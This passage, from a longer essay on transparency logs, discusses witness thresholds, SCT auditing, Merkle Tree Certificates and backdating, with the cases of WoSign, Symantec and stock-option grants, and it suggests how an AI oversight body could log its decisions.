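| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

Five signatures would not be enough even if every witness were honest, because the operator could show each version to half of them.

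Seven out of ten is the f = 3 case of a well-known rule. To cope with f witnesses who may cheat or fall silent, a log needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses and, at that minimum, a threshold of 2f + 1. *How Not to Be Censored* (2026) uses the same overlap argument for a network of computers that vote on transactions. Syta and colleagues acknowledge that witness cosigning is subject to this limit, but they made large numbers of witnesses practical. With more than 3,000 witnesses, even a thousand conspirators could not produce a split view.

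The rule works only if everyone relies on the same list of witnesses. If Ana's software trusts ten witnesses and Ben's trusts ten others, the operator can show them different versions of the log, each with enough signatures to be accepted. Witnesses must also keep the tree heads they have signed. A witness that loses them and starts afresh could sign a conflicting version in good faith, and would then count as dishonest under the rule.

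### CTng: monitors that talk before they sign

*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) redesigns Certificate Transparency to need fewer signatures. Monitors act as witnesses and compare tree heads with one another before signing. To withstand three dishonest monitors, CTng needs seven monitors and four signatures, instead of ten and seven. Four signatures out of seven would fail the quorum rule, since 2k is 8 and n + f is 10, so the safety must come from the monitors comparing tree heads.

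At the end of each period, every log sends its new certificates and a tree head to all the monitors. Each monitor forwards the first tree head it receives to the others, then waits long enough for any conflicting one to reach it. If one arrives, the two tree heads together prove misconduct, and the monitors circulate them. Otherwise, the monitor signs the tree head it received. If at most f monitors are dishonest, any f + 1 signatures include one from an honest monitor, which would have spotted a conflict. If a log's operator sends nothing, f + 1 monitors can sign a joint accusation without having to determine whether the operator withheld the data or the network failed.

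Certificates in CTng carry an inclusion proof instead of SCTs. The browser downloads the jointly signed tree heads from any source once per period, and can then check certificates without revealing which sites the user visits.

CTng's drawback is that it relies on timing. The monitors need roughly synchronised clocks, messages between honest monitors must arrive within a known time, and their network must stay connected when f of them misbehave. If an attacker could delay messages for longer than the waiting period, two honest monitors might sign conflicting tree heads. The quorum rule does not have this weakness because it depends only on counting.

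Website owners would also have to wait longer for certificates. An authority can't issue one until the log has published its tree head for the period, and Kong and colleagues guarantee only that the certificate will work within about two periods. To keep the wait short, CTng would probably need periods that last only minutes.

The prototype was fast enough for that. In a test with 32 monitors, eight logs and 400,000 certificates an hour, the last honest monitor had its signed tree heads ready after 33 seconds when the system was set to tolerate three dishonest monitors. Tolerating eight took 67 seconds, or 35 seconds if each log split its data among the monitors for them to reassemble. But the test used random data on virtual machines. Kong and colleagues say that CTng still needs a complete formal security proof and trials with real traffic between distant places.

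### Who runs the witnesses

Certificates may get something like witnesses through the IETF's proposed Merkle Tree Certificates, in which each authority keeps a log of what it issues. Each certificate combines an inclusion proof with signatures from the authority and from others who have checked the log. Chrome will require two signatures on a standalone certificate, one from the authority and one from a mirror, which keeps a copy of the log. Chrome's developers want a separate organisation to run the mirror, so that one operator's failure is less likely to hide a certificate from monitors. Apple requires three signatures, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026).

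If Chrome recognises several mirrors, a single mirror's signature doesn't satisfy the quorum rule, because an authority could send each mirror a different version of the log. But each mirror also holds the entries in the version it signed, so a monitor that reads every mirror would find the false certificate and detect the split view. This check would not work under another option that Chrome's developers listed, which would have made certificates smaller by requiring Chrome's own signature and no outside mirror's.

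Other kinds of log can use a general witness network, which is still small. Much of it comes from TrustFabric, the Google team that also maintains Google's certificate logs. The team built a small device called the ArmoredWitness. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* counts 15 of these devices, held by custodians around the world, and describes TrustFabric as the one "reputational unit" behind them all. Under the quorum rule, the devices add 15 to n, but a flaw in their shared software could also add 15 to f. The software is open source and its updates go into a public log, so a malicious update would at least be on record.

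TrustFabric also runs witnesses in the cloud. Google lists some for development and staging, and says a production witness is still in preparation. It warns that it may reset the development witnesses without notice, which would erase their record of what they had signed. *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes one that Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, runs on the same machine as its Tuscolo certificate logs. IPng, which also has certificate logs, offers a testing witness and a staging witness that run TrustFabric's software. All three organisations take their lists of logs from a shared site, witness-network.org, so a log operator can apply there once and get signatures from several witnesses.

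Meunier's *A witness ecosystem* describes a Cloudflare service that acts as both auditor and witness for logs of encryption keys. The messaging app Signal requires auditors' signatures on its own key log.

Geomys's witness and the others are independent of an oversight body, though Geomys's witness would be little use as a check on Geomys's own logs. Most of these witnesses offer a test service on a best-effort basis, and the same few people write the software and run the logs. Syta and colleagues looked for witnesses with a stake of their own, such as a country's banks for the ledger of a national digital currency. An AI oversight body might ask foreign regulators, universities, courts and the AI developers themselves to act as witnesses. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, no single government should be able to give orders to four of them.

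## Records that never reach the log

Witnesses can confirm that a log has only grown, but they can't tell what is missing from it. A record may be missing because the log's operator promised to add it and didn't, in which case the operator's signed promise is evidence of the failure. It may also be missing because the authority never submitted it. The log then has no trace of the record, so any remedy has to come from outside the log.

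### Promises the operator doesn't keep

Suppose a dishonest authority issues a false certificate for Ana's bank, and two log operators sign SCTs (promises to add it) but leave it out of their trees. Ana's browser accepts the certificate. Monitors don't see it because they read only what is in the trees. Gossip doesn't help either, because the certificate is missing from everyone's version. Both operators have to leave it out, because monitors will find it if either one adds it.

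The evidence is the SCT in Ana's browser. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* explains that an SCT exposes the omission when the operator can't produce a matching inclusion proof. *SoK*, a 2022 review by Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues at Google, points out that only browsers reliably come across SCTs in use. But browsers can't ask the logs about them without revealing which sites their users visit. The logs are also too big for browsers to keep their own copies. In 2022 the active logs held 5.8 billion certificates, and the hashes alone took up 185.6 gigabytes.

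Chrome checks a small random sample instead, a practice known as SCT auditing. Stark and Thompson (2020), in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, designed the first version for users who had already agreed to share extra data with Google for security purposes. Their browsers send Google a sample of certificates and SCTs, and Google looks them up in its own copies of the logs, so other log operators learn nothing about the user. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, proposed extending this to everyone who hasn't switched off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous websites. For these users, the browser reveals less:

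1. It picks a connection at random and selects one of the certificate's SCTs.
2. It skips the check if the SCT is on a list of up to 1,024 popular ones that Google has already sent it.
3. Otherwise, it hashes the log entry that should exist and sends Google only the first part of the hash.
4. Google replies with all the hashes it knows that start the same way.
5. If the right hash isn't among them, the browser uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the site's name.

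Each browser can send at most three of these uploads in total. The scheme excludes people who turn Safe Browsing off, as a Chrome engineer confirmed in the discussion under Wang's *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (2022).

Chrome sends Google only part of a hash, which is meant to hide the site among many others. Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, told the engineers that this protects privacy much less than they had calculated. More than 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains, so Google can usually narrow the site down to about two candidates. DeBlasio conceded the oversight but still considered it "a pretty small privacy compromise" because Chrome rarely makes these checks.

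### The odds of catching an omission

If n browsers receive a certificate and each independently checks it with probability p, the chance that none of them checks it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance that nobody checks is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that the omission is discovered is about 63%. Chrome's public design document used p = 0.001 to analyse privacy, but the engineers told Lehmkuhl that the software's real rate is one in 10,000.

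| Browsers that receive the certificate | Chance of a check at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a check at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Reloading the page many times does little to raise the chance of a check, because Chrome remembers its decision about a set of SCTs for a while. If each of the 298,140 addresses in the 2011 attack on Iranian users had been one Chrome browser, an attack of that size would have led to roughly 30 checks at Chrome's real rate, and an attack on a single dissident would almost certainly have led to none.

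The formula also assumes that the reports arrive. Stark and Thompson list several ways an attacker could keep reports from arriving. The attacker could block them while the victim stays on a network the attacker controls, or watch the traffic beforehand to work out who shares data with Google and avoid attacking them. Stark and Thompson expected that a "sufficiently determined or lucky attacker" would always be able to evade auditing.

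DeBlasio likewise told Lehmkuhl that auditing works well for finding accidents but isn't effective against targeted attacks. The accidents it has found include certificates that the log Sabre 2025h1 failed to add in time. Chrome would have to check far more often to catch targeted attacks, which it can't do because of the weakness Lehmkuhl found. Lehmkuhl suggested checking less popular sites four times as often, which would raise the total number of checks by only about 15% but would require a more private lookup method.

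Until April 2022, Chrome had a cruder safeguard, which required one of a certificate's SCTs to come from a log run by Google. Ristić (2022) explains in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* that the rule dates from when there were few other operators, and that Chrome dropped it after auditing began. The old rule made everyone depend on Google, but it applied to every certificate. A check on one connection in 10,000 looks like a poor replacement for someone in Ana's position.

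### No effect unless logged

If the authority never submits the false certificate, there is no SCT to audit. Certificate Transparency deals with this through the browser. According to a 2015 draft of the specification, the intention was for browsers to eventually refuse unlogged certificates, "effectively forcing" authorities to log everything they issue. Under Google Chrome's policy, unlogged certificates "will simply fail to validate" and don't count as violations.

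This is a better deterrent than a fine, which can be imposed only after someone discovers the omission. The authority can sign certificates in secret, but Chrome shows an error page when an attacker presents one without SCTs. To get SCTs, the attacker must either let monitors see the false certificate or find log operators willing to break their promise to publish it.

People have little reason to keep an act out of a log if the act has no effect without proof that it was logged. The law sometimes works this way too. In England, the buyer of registered land does not become its legal owner until the registry records the transfer, so almost all buyers register without being chased.

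The deterrent depends on browsers checking that certificates have been logged. Chrome doesn't require logging for certificates from authorities that a device's owner has added, such as an employer's own. It also stops requiring SCTs if its list of logs is more than 70 days old, so that outdated browsers don't reject certificates recorded in logs missing from their lists. An unlogged certificate could therefore still work against someone whose browser is that out of date.

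### Certificates that come out of the log

Under the current system, an authority signs first and then asks a log to promise to include the certificate. With Merkle Tree Certificates, the authority first adds an entry to its own log and then signs the new tree head. According to the IETF draft, this signature certifies that the authority issued every entry in the tree. The website gets its certificate, with the inclusion proof, only after outside parties have signed too.

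There is no SCT, so the log has no promise to break and Chrome has nothing to audit. In 2022, Meiklejohn and colleagues ruled out putting inclusion proofs in certificates, partly because logs could take up to 12 hours to publish a new tree head and customers expected certificates within minutes or hours. The newer logs add entries within seconds, which has largely removed that obstacle.

The main reason for the change is that signatures able to withstand quantum computers are large. One standard scheme uses 2,420 bytes per signature, compared with 64 for those in common use today, and a certificate with SCTs needs several signatures. In the new design, one signature on a tree head can cover millions of certificates.

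Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says that "it is impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree". The certificate does have to be in a tree, but whether that tree is public depends on who else has to sign. An authority could build a private tree containing the false certificate, sign the tree head and produce a valid inclusion proof. Chrome requires a mirror's signature, which is meant to prevent this. Its test-phase rules expect mirrors to be online 99% of the time and to keep each entry for at least 14 days after the certificate expires.

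A dishonest authority would therefore need the help of a dishonest mirror. That may not be much harder than cheating today, when an authority that runs its own log needs the help of only one other operator. Ivezic reports that Apple will require a third signature and limit certificates to seven days, so a false certificate would also expire sooner.

Chrome and Cloudflare have been testing a smaller variant that carries no signatures. Chrome's servers check the log periodically and send browsers a set of approved top hashes, and the browser checks the certificate's inclusion proof against them. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* describes a trial with 1,000 domains and half the users of a Chrome test version. The median time to set up a connection fell from 116 to 105 milliseconds. But every test certificate was backed by an ordinary one, and DeBlasio's plan for the experiment left out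 independent mirrors. The experiment showed that the format is fast enough, but didn't test the protection against a private tree.

Google plans to let established log operators issue the new certificates in the first quarter of 2027 and to admit other authorities in the third quarter. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, confirmed that the certificates should be available "very early next year" and that most other major browsers had announced support. Cloudflare also intends to start issuing them in the first quarter (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*).

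### Servers that a phone will refuse

Apple applies the same rule to software. When an iPhone needs a larger AI model than it can run itself, it sends the request to a service called Private Cloud Compute, which has to decrypt personal data to answer. Users ordinarily can't tell what software a distant server runs. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone checks. In a process called attestation, hardware in the server signs a statement containing hashes of the running software. The phone compares these hashes with a public log of releases and encrypts the request only to servers that match, so a server running unlogged software can't read it.

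Meta has a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the app compares the server's attestation with a ledger kept by a third party before it connects. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security assessment that Meta commissioned, identifies the third party as Cloudflare, which logs both the server software and hashes of the prompts given to the language model.

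As with certificates, a log entry doesn't show that the software is harmless. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so researchers may not be able to examine a bad release until it has been handling people's data for weeks.

Another difference from the web is that Apple writes the software on both the server and the phone, and Meta writes the WhatsApp app, whereas DigiNotar had no say in what Firefox accepted. Either company could in principle send out an update that skips the check. Researchers might find the update on users' devices, so the check still offers some protection, but the rule works best when the relying party is independent of the authority it is checking.

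### Acts that need nobody's acceptance

A certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, but many official acts take effect without anyone outside the agency having to accept them. A police officer who looks up a former partner in a database gets the information immediately. A food inspector who finds rats and takes a bribe not to report them produces no document that anyone could refuse, and neither does a regulator who decides not to open an investigation.

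The oversight of certificate authorities has a similar gap. Browsers don't require evidence that an authority checked who controls a domain, so a certificate issued without that check works like any other. Google says it is exploring ways to make this evidence public so that anyone could verify it.

The law can sometimes create a relying party. In Britain, most cars more than three years old need an annual roadworthiness test, and the owner can't tax the car unless the test is on record, so the owner needs the garage to record the result. This ensures that required tests get recorded, but it can't stop a garage from recording a pass for a car it never inspected. A rule like this also can't reveal a decision not to act against someone.

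The rule also fails when the only party relying on a record wants it kept secret. If a regulator privately assures a company that it won't enforce a regulation, the company relies on that assurance but has no reason to insist on a log entry. To cover an oversight body's exemptions, the rule would therefore have to require someone other than the exempt developer, such as a supplier, to refuse to act on an unlogged exemption.

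### Numbers and receipts

Even when no one can refuse an unlogged act, numbering can reveal some omissions. The number has to be assigned before the record reaches the log, for instance when an agency opens a case, because a record that nobody submits never gets a position in the log. If the log then contains cases 41, 42 and 44, anyone can ask what happened to 43. The agency should have to log cancelled cases too, or it could explain every gap as a cancellation.

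Case numbers are more useful for finding missing records when outsiders can see them. If an agency numbers its cases consecutively from 1, and a company receives a letter about case 60 when the log holds only 45 cases, at least 15 are missing from the log. The numbers can't be used to find a case that the agency never numbered.

Position numbers also make a broken promise easier to prove. With an old-style SCT, an auditor has to search the whole log or ask for an inclusion proof that the operator may never send. If an SCT from a static log promises position 43, and an inclusion proof shows a different certificate there, the operator has signed two statements that can't both be true. Heimberger's *SCT Auditing* notes that the position also makes private information retrieval more practical. This method fetches a database record without revealing which one, and it could eventually let browsers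 check far more SCTs without exposing their users. Merkle Tree Certificates go further by using the position as the certificate's serial number.

An SCT is in effect a receipt, and other institutions could issue similar receipts. An inspector could give the inspected company a signed note with the case number, the date and a promise that a record will be in the log within a week. If the record doesn't appear, the company can prove that the inspector's office broke its promise.

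The company may be reluctant to complain in its own name. Meiklejohn and colleagues discuss a design in which someone could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they hold an SCT for a missing entry without revealing which entry it is. But the auditor couldn't tell whether ten reports concerned one missing entry or ten, and couldn't ask the operator what had happened. Past decisions to remove a log have involved long discussions of the details, so Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that auditors need concrete evidence.

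Receipts are useful only if their holders produce them. Ana's browser holds the SCT for the false certificate, but Ana doesn't know anything is wrong, so Chrome has to collect samples of SCTs. A company that passed an inspection has good reason to show its receipt if the record disappears, but one that received a secret favour would probably keep its receipt private or never ask for one.

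## Backdating: what a log proves about time

Officials who do log a record can still put a false date on it. Suppose a factory exceeds its emissions limit in April. In June the regulator grants it an exemption and dates the document 2 March, so that the April emissions look lawful. Four times matter here:

- **The act:** officials grant the exemption on 3 June.
- **The written date:** they write 2 March on it.
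- **Logging:** the exemption goes into a public log on 5 June.
- **First reading:** a journalist downloads the log on 9 June.

The log can show roughly when the entry was added, as long as outsiders have been keeping its tree heads. It can't directly show when officials made the decision. The log hashes the written date like any other text, without checking that it's true.

### Stamps that depend on their neighbours

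Cryptographers worked on this problem two decades before Certificate Transparency. *The Tricky Cryptographic Hash Function* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces their interest to a 1989 dispute at MIT over whether a scientist had fraudulently altered laboratory notebooks. An appeals panel later found the charge unproven. A late insertion in a paper notebook leaves marks because the pages are numbered and sewn in, but a digital file can be changed without leaving any.

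A service can guard against backdating by adding the time to a document's hash and signing the result, but only if the service is honest. Haber and Stornetta (1991) pointed out in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* that nothing prevents it from signing a false time for a friend. They proposed linking each stamp to the ones around it. Suppose a customer, Carla, submits the hash of her document, and the service numbers her request 500. The service signs a stamp containing the time, her hash and the details of stamp 499. When request 501 arrives, the service also tells Carla who made it.

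If someone doubts Carla's stamp, they can ask customer 501 for their stamp, which should contain Carla's hash. They can go on to 502, or back to 499. To replace Carla's document with a different one, the service would have to change stamp 501, which another customer already holds. The service can't prepare a stamp for next Friday either, because that stamp must contain the requests that come just before it, and nobody knows those yet. According to Haber and Stornetta, the only fraud left is to invent a whole chain of stamps, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

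Publishing hashes in newspapers made backdating much harder. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a Merkle tree, so that one top hash could cover a large batch of documents, and suggested printing the hash in newspaper advertisements, which libraries keep on microfilm. May's *coming soon* (1994) reproduces a message in which Haber says they had been doing this weekly for more than two years. The hashes ran in the Sunday *New York Times*, among the public and commercial notices. To backdate a document to before a given Sunday, a forger would have had to replace copies of the paper all over the country.

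Timestamps also become less reliable as hash functions weaken. Garfinkel relays Haber's puzzle about a document stamped in 1997 using MD5. In 2004, researchers showed how to find two inputs with the same MD5 hash. A new stamp on the document alone proves only that it exists now. The owner should instead stamp the document and its 1997 certificate together, while it is still infeasible to forge a document that matches the old hash. Haber and Stornetta had originally suggested renewing the certificate alone, a mistake that Bayer and colleagues corrected. Anyone who keeps official records in a log for decades will probably have to renew the timestamps at least once.

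### WoSign's Sunday

Another ageing hash function, SHA-1, led to the best-documented case of backdating on the web. The industry's rules banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the certificate's start date, which the certificate authority chooses. An authority could therefore sign a SHA-1 certificate in 2016, date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it. Some customers wanted such certificates because equipment like old payment terminals couldn't handle anything newer.

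Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, the report of its 2016 investigation, presents evidence that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated certificates. WoSign's staff seemed to issue one type of SHA-1 certificate by hand. The start times on these certificates fell almost entirely within Chinese working hours, with a dip at lunchtime. But 62 of them were dated Sunday, 20 December 2015, with times scattered over all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it highly unlikely that employees had come in for "a marathon 24-hour period" to approve a record number of requests.

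That evidence is circumstantial, but six of the 62 certificates provide better evidence because they contain SCTs, and a certificate can't be older than the SCTs it contains. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists three with SCTs from 4, 5 and 18 January 2016, after the ban. The other three had SCTs from 31 December, which proves that their dates were false but not that they breached the ban. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this class with SCTs, and in all the others the certificate date and the SCT date were no more than 51 hours apart.

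WoSign conceded that it had wrongly issued the six and blamed delays and a software bug. It also conceded that it had wrongly issued two that a security researcher obtained by changing one setting in a service run by StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority that WoSign had quietly bought. According to Wilson's *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date*, the researcher reported this on 1 July 2016, more than six months after the date on the certificates. WoSign insisted that the rest were genuine 2015 certificates, and without SCTs nobody could prove otherwise.

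StartCom had also issued a SHA-1 certificate dated 20 December 2015 to Tyro, an Australian payments company. It first appeared in a log on 8 June 2016, the day after Tyro's old certificate expired. This didn't prove that StartCom had made it in June, since Tyro could have bought it in December and kept it unused. Mozilla concluded from other evidence that StartCom had backdated it. StartCom's website had been closed for an upgrade on 20 December, Tyro had always bought from other authorities, and the certificate had an odd mixture of features shared only by a companion certificate for Tyro's test site.

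The punishment had the same weakness as the rule WoSign had evaded, because it relied on the date the authority wrote on the certificate. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October 2016. Mozilla knew about the weakness and threatened permanent removal if it found any more backdating. Chrome used the same cut-off, but Whalley (2016) said in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* that Chrome would keep accepting older certificates only if they met its logging policy or belonged to known customers. Ristić (2017) observed that without widespread logging there was no way to verify a certificate's dates.

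### Between two tree heads

Suppose witnesses signed the regulator's log at noon on 4 June, when it had six entries, and again at noon on 5 June, when it had eight. The factory's exemption is entry 7.

1. An inclusion proof shows that the exemption is at position 7 under the second tree head, so it was in the log by noon on 5 June.
2. A consistency proof shows that the log's first six entries are the same six that the first tree head covered.
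3. Position 7 comes after those six, so the exemption was not yet in the witnessed log at noon on 4 June.

The exemption therefore entered the witnessed log between those two times, whatever date it bears. (Strictly, an identical copy could be among the first six entries. Anyone can read them to check, and the regulator would be the first to point it out.)

A log can date an entry only to within the gap between witnessed tree heads, which is a day with daily signatures or a week with a weekly newspaper notice. A regulator that wanted the option of backdating entries could stop asking for signatures for a month, so the schedule should be fixed in advance, and readers should treat a missed signature as a fault.

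The signatures also don't show that anyone could read the exemption on 5 June. Witnesses don't need to see the text, so the regulator could have withheld it until the journalist downloaded it on 9 June. Only someone who tried to download it earlier would know.

### Whose clock

A tree head includes a time, but the log's operator sets it. The operator could sign a tree head in June and date it 2 March, and if no outsider has kept a real one from the spring, no one can show that the date is false. When a regulator runs its own log, the log's timestamp is no better evidence than the date on the document, because the same organisation wrote both. The SCTs were strong evidence against WoSign because the times came from Google's log servers rather than from WoSign.

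Chrome now relies on log operators' clocks when it cuts off an authority. On 30 May 2025 Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome was withdrawing its default trust in two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. Chrome rejects their certificates if the earliest SCT is later than 31 July 2025, so an authority can no longer evade the cut-off just by backdating the certificate. But because only the earliest SCT counts, it could still do so with the help of one log operator willing to backdate an SCT. That operator would risk being caught, because a log must add a certificate within its merge delay. If an SCT is dated July and the certificate enters the tree in September, anyone who kept a tree head from August can prove that the operator either missed the merge deadline or lied about the time.

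Witnesses' timestamps are stronger because they come from several clocks, none of which the operator controls. Suppose seven witnesses have signed a tree head and up to three of them are dishonest. A reader can sort the seven times and take the fourth. At least one of the four earliest times comes from an honest witness, and so does at least one of the four latest, so the fourth time is no earlier than the earliest honest time and no later than the latest.

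Haber and Stornetta proposed a similar way to avoid a central service. Their scheme uses the document's hash to choose k customers at random, all of whom must sign it with the time. If a fraction ε of customers are corrupt, a forger has to try about (1/ε)ᵏ versions of the document to find one for which all the chosen customers are accomplices. Even if 90% of customers are corrupt, requiring 500 signatures would mean about 8 × 10²² attempts.

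### No older than this morning

Logging a document shows that it existed by a certain time. To show that it did not exist earlier, Bayer and colleagues describe including a report of events that nobody could have predicted. Kidnappers photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper for this reason. If an inspector's report quotes an unpredictable value published at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and witnesses sign a tree head that includes the report at noon on Wednesday, the inspector must have finished the report between those two times.

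The value a report quotes has to be hard to guess. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, and a computer could prepare a version of the report for each and keep the one with the winning numbers. A log's top hash has far too many possible values for that, but someone who writes all the entries can predict it. Haber and Stornetta could rely on the service not knowing which customers would come next. A regulator that writes every entry in its own log could draft next week's entries today and calculate the top hash from them. It should instead quote a witness's latest signature, which it can't produce without the witness's key.

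A fresh value makes it harder to pass off an old document as new, but it doesn't prevent backdating. An official who wants the factory's exemption to look three months old can leave the value out or copy one from March. An inspector can also make last year's report look new by pasting in Tuesday's value. The value is more useful when it is hard to separate from the evidence, such as on a card photographed with a pressure gauge, although someone could edit the photograph. Haber and Stornetta saw that stamping can establish both the earliest and latest possible time of an act only if it is part of the act. Their example was a telephone exchange that can't connect a call without information from the previous one, but few official decisions work that way.

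### Decisions that spend months in a drawer

The regulator may have granted the exemption on 2 March and then forgotten to log it until June. The log would look the same if officials had made up the March decision on 3 June, and no cryptographic method can distinguish the two cases.

A maximum delay makes the distinction less important. If the regulator must log every exemption within two days, one dated 2 March and logged on 5 June breaks the rules either way. The regulator can still backdate by up to two days, so the limit should be short.

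American companies provide a test of such a rule. A stock option usually lets an executive buy shares at the market price on the day of the grant, so pretending that the grant took place on an earlier day, when the price was lower, makes the option more valuable. From 29 August 2002 executives had to report grants within two business days. Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, compared share returns in the 20 trading days after each grant with those in the 20 days before. Without manipulation, the difference should be negative about half the time. If a fraction p of grants are manipulated and always show a positive difference, the negative fraction q is (1 − p)/2, so p = 1 − 2q. For unscheduled grants at the market price, they estimated:

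| Grants | Share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all | 10.0% |
| After the rule, reported on time | 7.0% |
| After the rule, reported late | 19.9% |

Among grants reported within one day, the estimate was only 0.3%. Their earlier paper, *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants* (2006), found that the suspicious price pattern tended to grow with the reporting delay. These are inferences from share prices, and companies that wanted to backdate had a reason to report late, so the table doesn't show how much manipulation the delay itself caused. Still, the deadline seems to have helped a good deal. Companies still reported 13% of grants late in 2005, and the deadline would have helped more if they had kept to it.

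Under a stricter rule, a decision would take effect only when it is logged. The exemption would then cover emissions only from 5 June onwards, so backdating it would not help the factory. The April emissions would remain unlawful even if the regulator had honestly decided in March. Land registries already work this way, and Todd, a Bitcoin developer, notes that under one such system, Torrens registration, the first of two competing transfers takes priority. Backdating would not have helped WoSign's customers either if every certificate had needed an SCT and browsers had applied the SHA-1 deadline to the SCT's timestamp.

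The rule would delay an urgent exemption if the log were down. It also can't help with acts that need nobody's acceptance, such as inspections, so the main safeguard for those has to be a short maximum delay.

### Twelve winners of one election

In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the next president. To avoid influencing voters, they published only the hash of their prediction and promised to release the document after the election. They had in fact prepared twelve documents, each naming a different winner. Barack Obama and John McCain were among the names, and all twelve documents had the same hash.

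Stevens and colleagues disclosed the trick immediately because they wanted to persuade people to stop using MD5. Nobody knows how to produce such collisions with SHA-256. But a cheat can use a log without breaking the hash function, by logging twelve separate commitments, waiting for the election and opening only the one that names the winner. The inclusion proof will be valid, and the witnesses' timestamps will correctly show that the prediction was in the log a year earlier. As the developer rot13maxi (2022) explained on a Bitcoin mailing list, a timestamp doesn't show whether a document is unique.

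A regulator could do this with two entries. In March it logs one sealed decision that grants the factory's exemption and another that refuses it, and in June it opens whichever has become convenient. A maximum delay would not prevent this, because both entries were logged on time.

One remedy is to allow only one commitment per numbered case and leave the case number readable. If case 41 has two commitments, anyone can see the conflict without opening either. If the regulator changes its mind, it can log an amendment as a separate entry, which takes effect only from the time it is logged. But the regulator could still create cases 41 and 42 for the same factory and commit to a different answer in each.

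The log therefore also needs a rule that the regulator must open every commitment by a date fixed at the time of logging. The regulator would then have to open both case 41 and case 42, which would make the contradiction public. The regulator might claim to have lost the random number needed to open case 42. To remove the advantage of doing so, the rule could also prevent any sealed decision from March from counting until all the March commitments are open. If the loss were accidental, that would be harsh on everyone else with a decision from March, so the regulator should deposit copies of the random numbers with a court or another independent body.

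Compulsory opening can take as long as the deadline allows. If the regulator may keep its decisions sealed for ten years, it can show the factory's owner whichever version it likes, and the public won't discover the other one until the ten years are up.

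## What monitors have caught and missed, and who can be blamed

A log entry can be false even if it was logged on time and everyone can read it. Someone then has to notice it (detection), show who was responsible (attribution) and impose a penalty (sanction). One can happen without the others. DigiNotar's signature was on every false certificate its intruder made, so attribution was easy, but detection took seven weeks. Certificate logs mainly help with detection. Attribution relies mostly on the certificate authority's signature, and browser makers decide on sanctions.

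### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

In 2015 Symantec, an American security company, was one of the largest certificate authorities. Since 1 January, Chrome had required logging for "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority also checks the applicant's legal identity, but it didn't yet require it for ordinary certificates. In mid-September Google found in the logs a precertificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a Symantec subsidiary, had issued it. According to SecurityWeek, Symantec said the precertificate was only for testing.

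Symantec investigated and admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Google checked that admission against the logs and replied on 28 October that it had found several more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Mozilla dates the practice back to April 2009, so it had gone on for more than six years before the logs exposed it.

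Google first sanctioned Symantec by making it log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer of Cert Spotter found additional suspicious certificates in the logs, and the inquiry spread to partner companies that issued certificates in Symantec's name. That March, Chrome's developers alleged that Symantec had wrongly issued more than 30,000 certificates, Ars Technica reported. Symantec disputed the number, which included every certificate from partners whose checks Google no longer trusted, whether or not the certificate was false.

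Symantec had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015, so rejecting them all at once would have cut people off from much of the web. Chrome instead phased them out, finishing in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Full rejection came three years after the first detection, although nobody doubted who had signed the certificates.

Mozilla could remove Certinomis, a much smaller French authority, with far less disruption, and did so in 2019 after a series of failures. In one, Certinomis vouched for StartCom after browsers had stopped trusting StartCom's new certificates.

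### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare runs a free service there that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Someone who held one of the certificates and could intercept a user's traffic might have read those lookups or sent the user to the wrong site. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone did. Fina said it had been testing its own systems and that someone had entered the wrong address.

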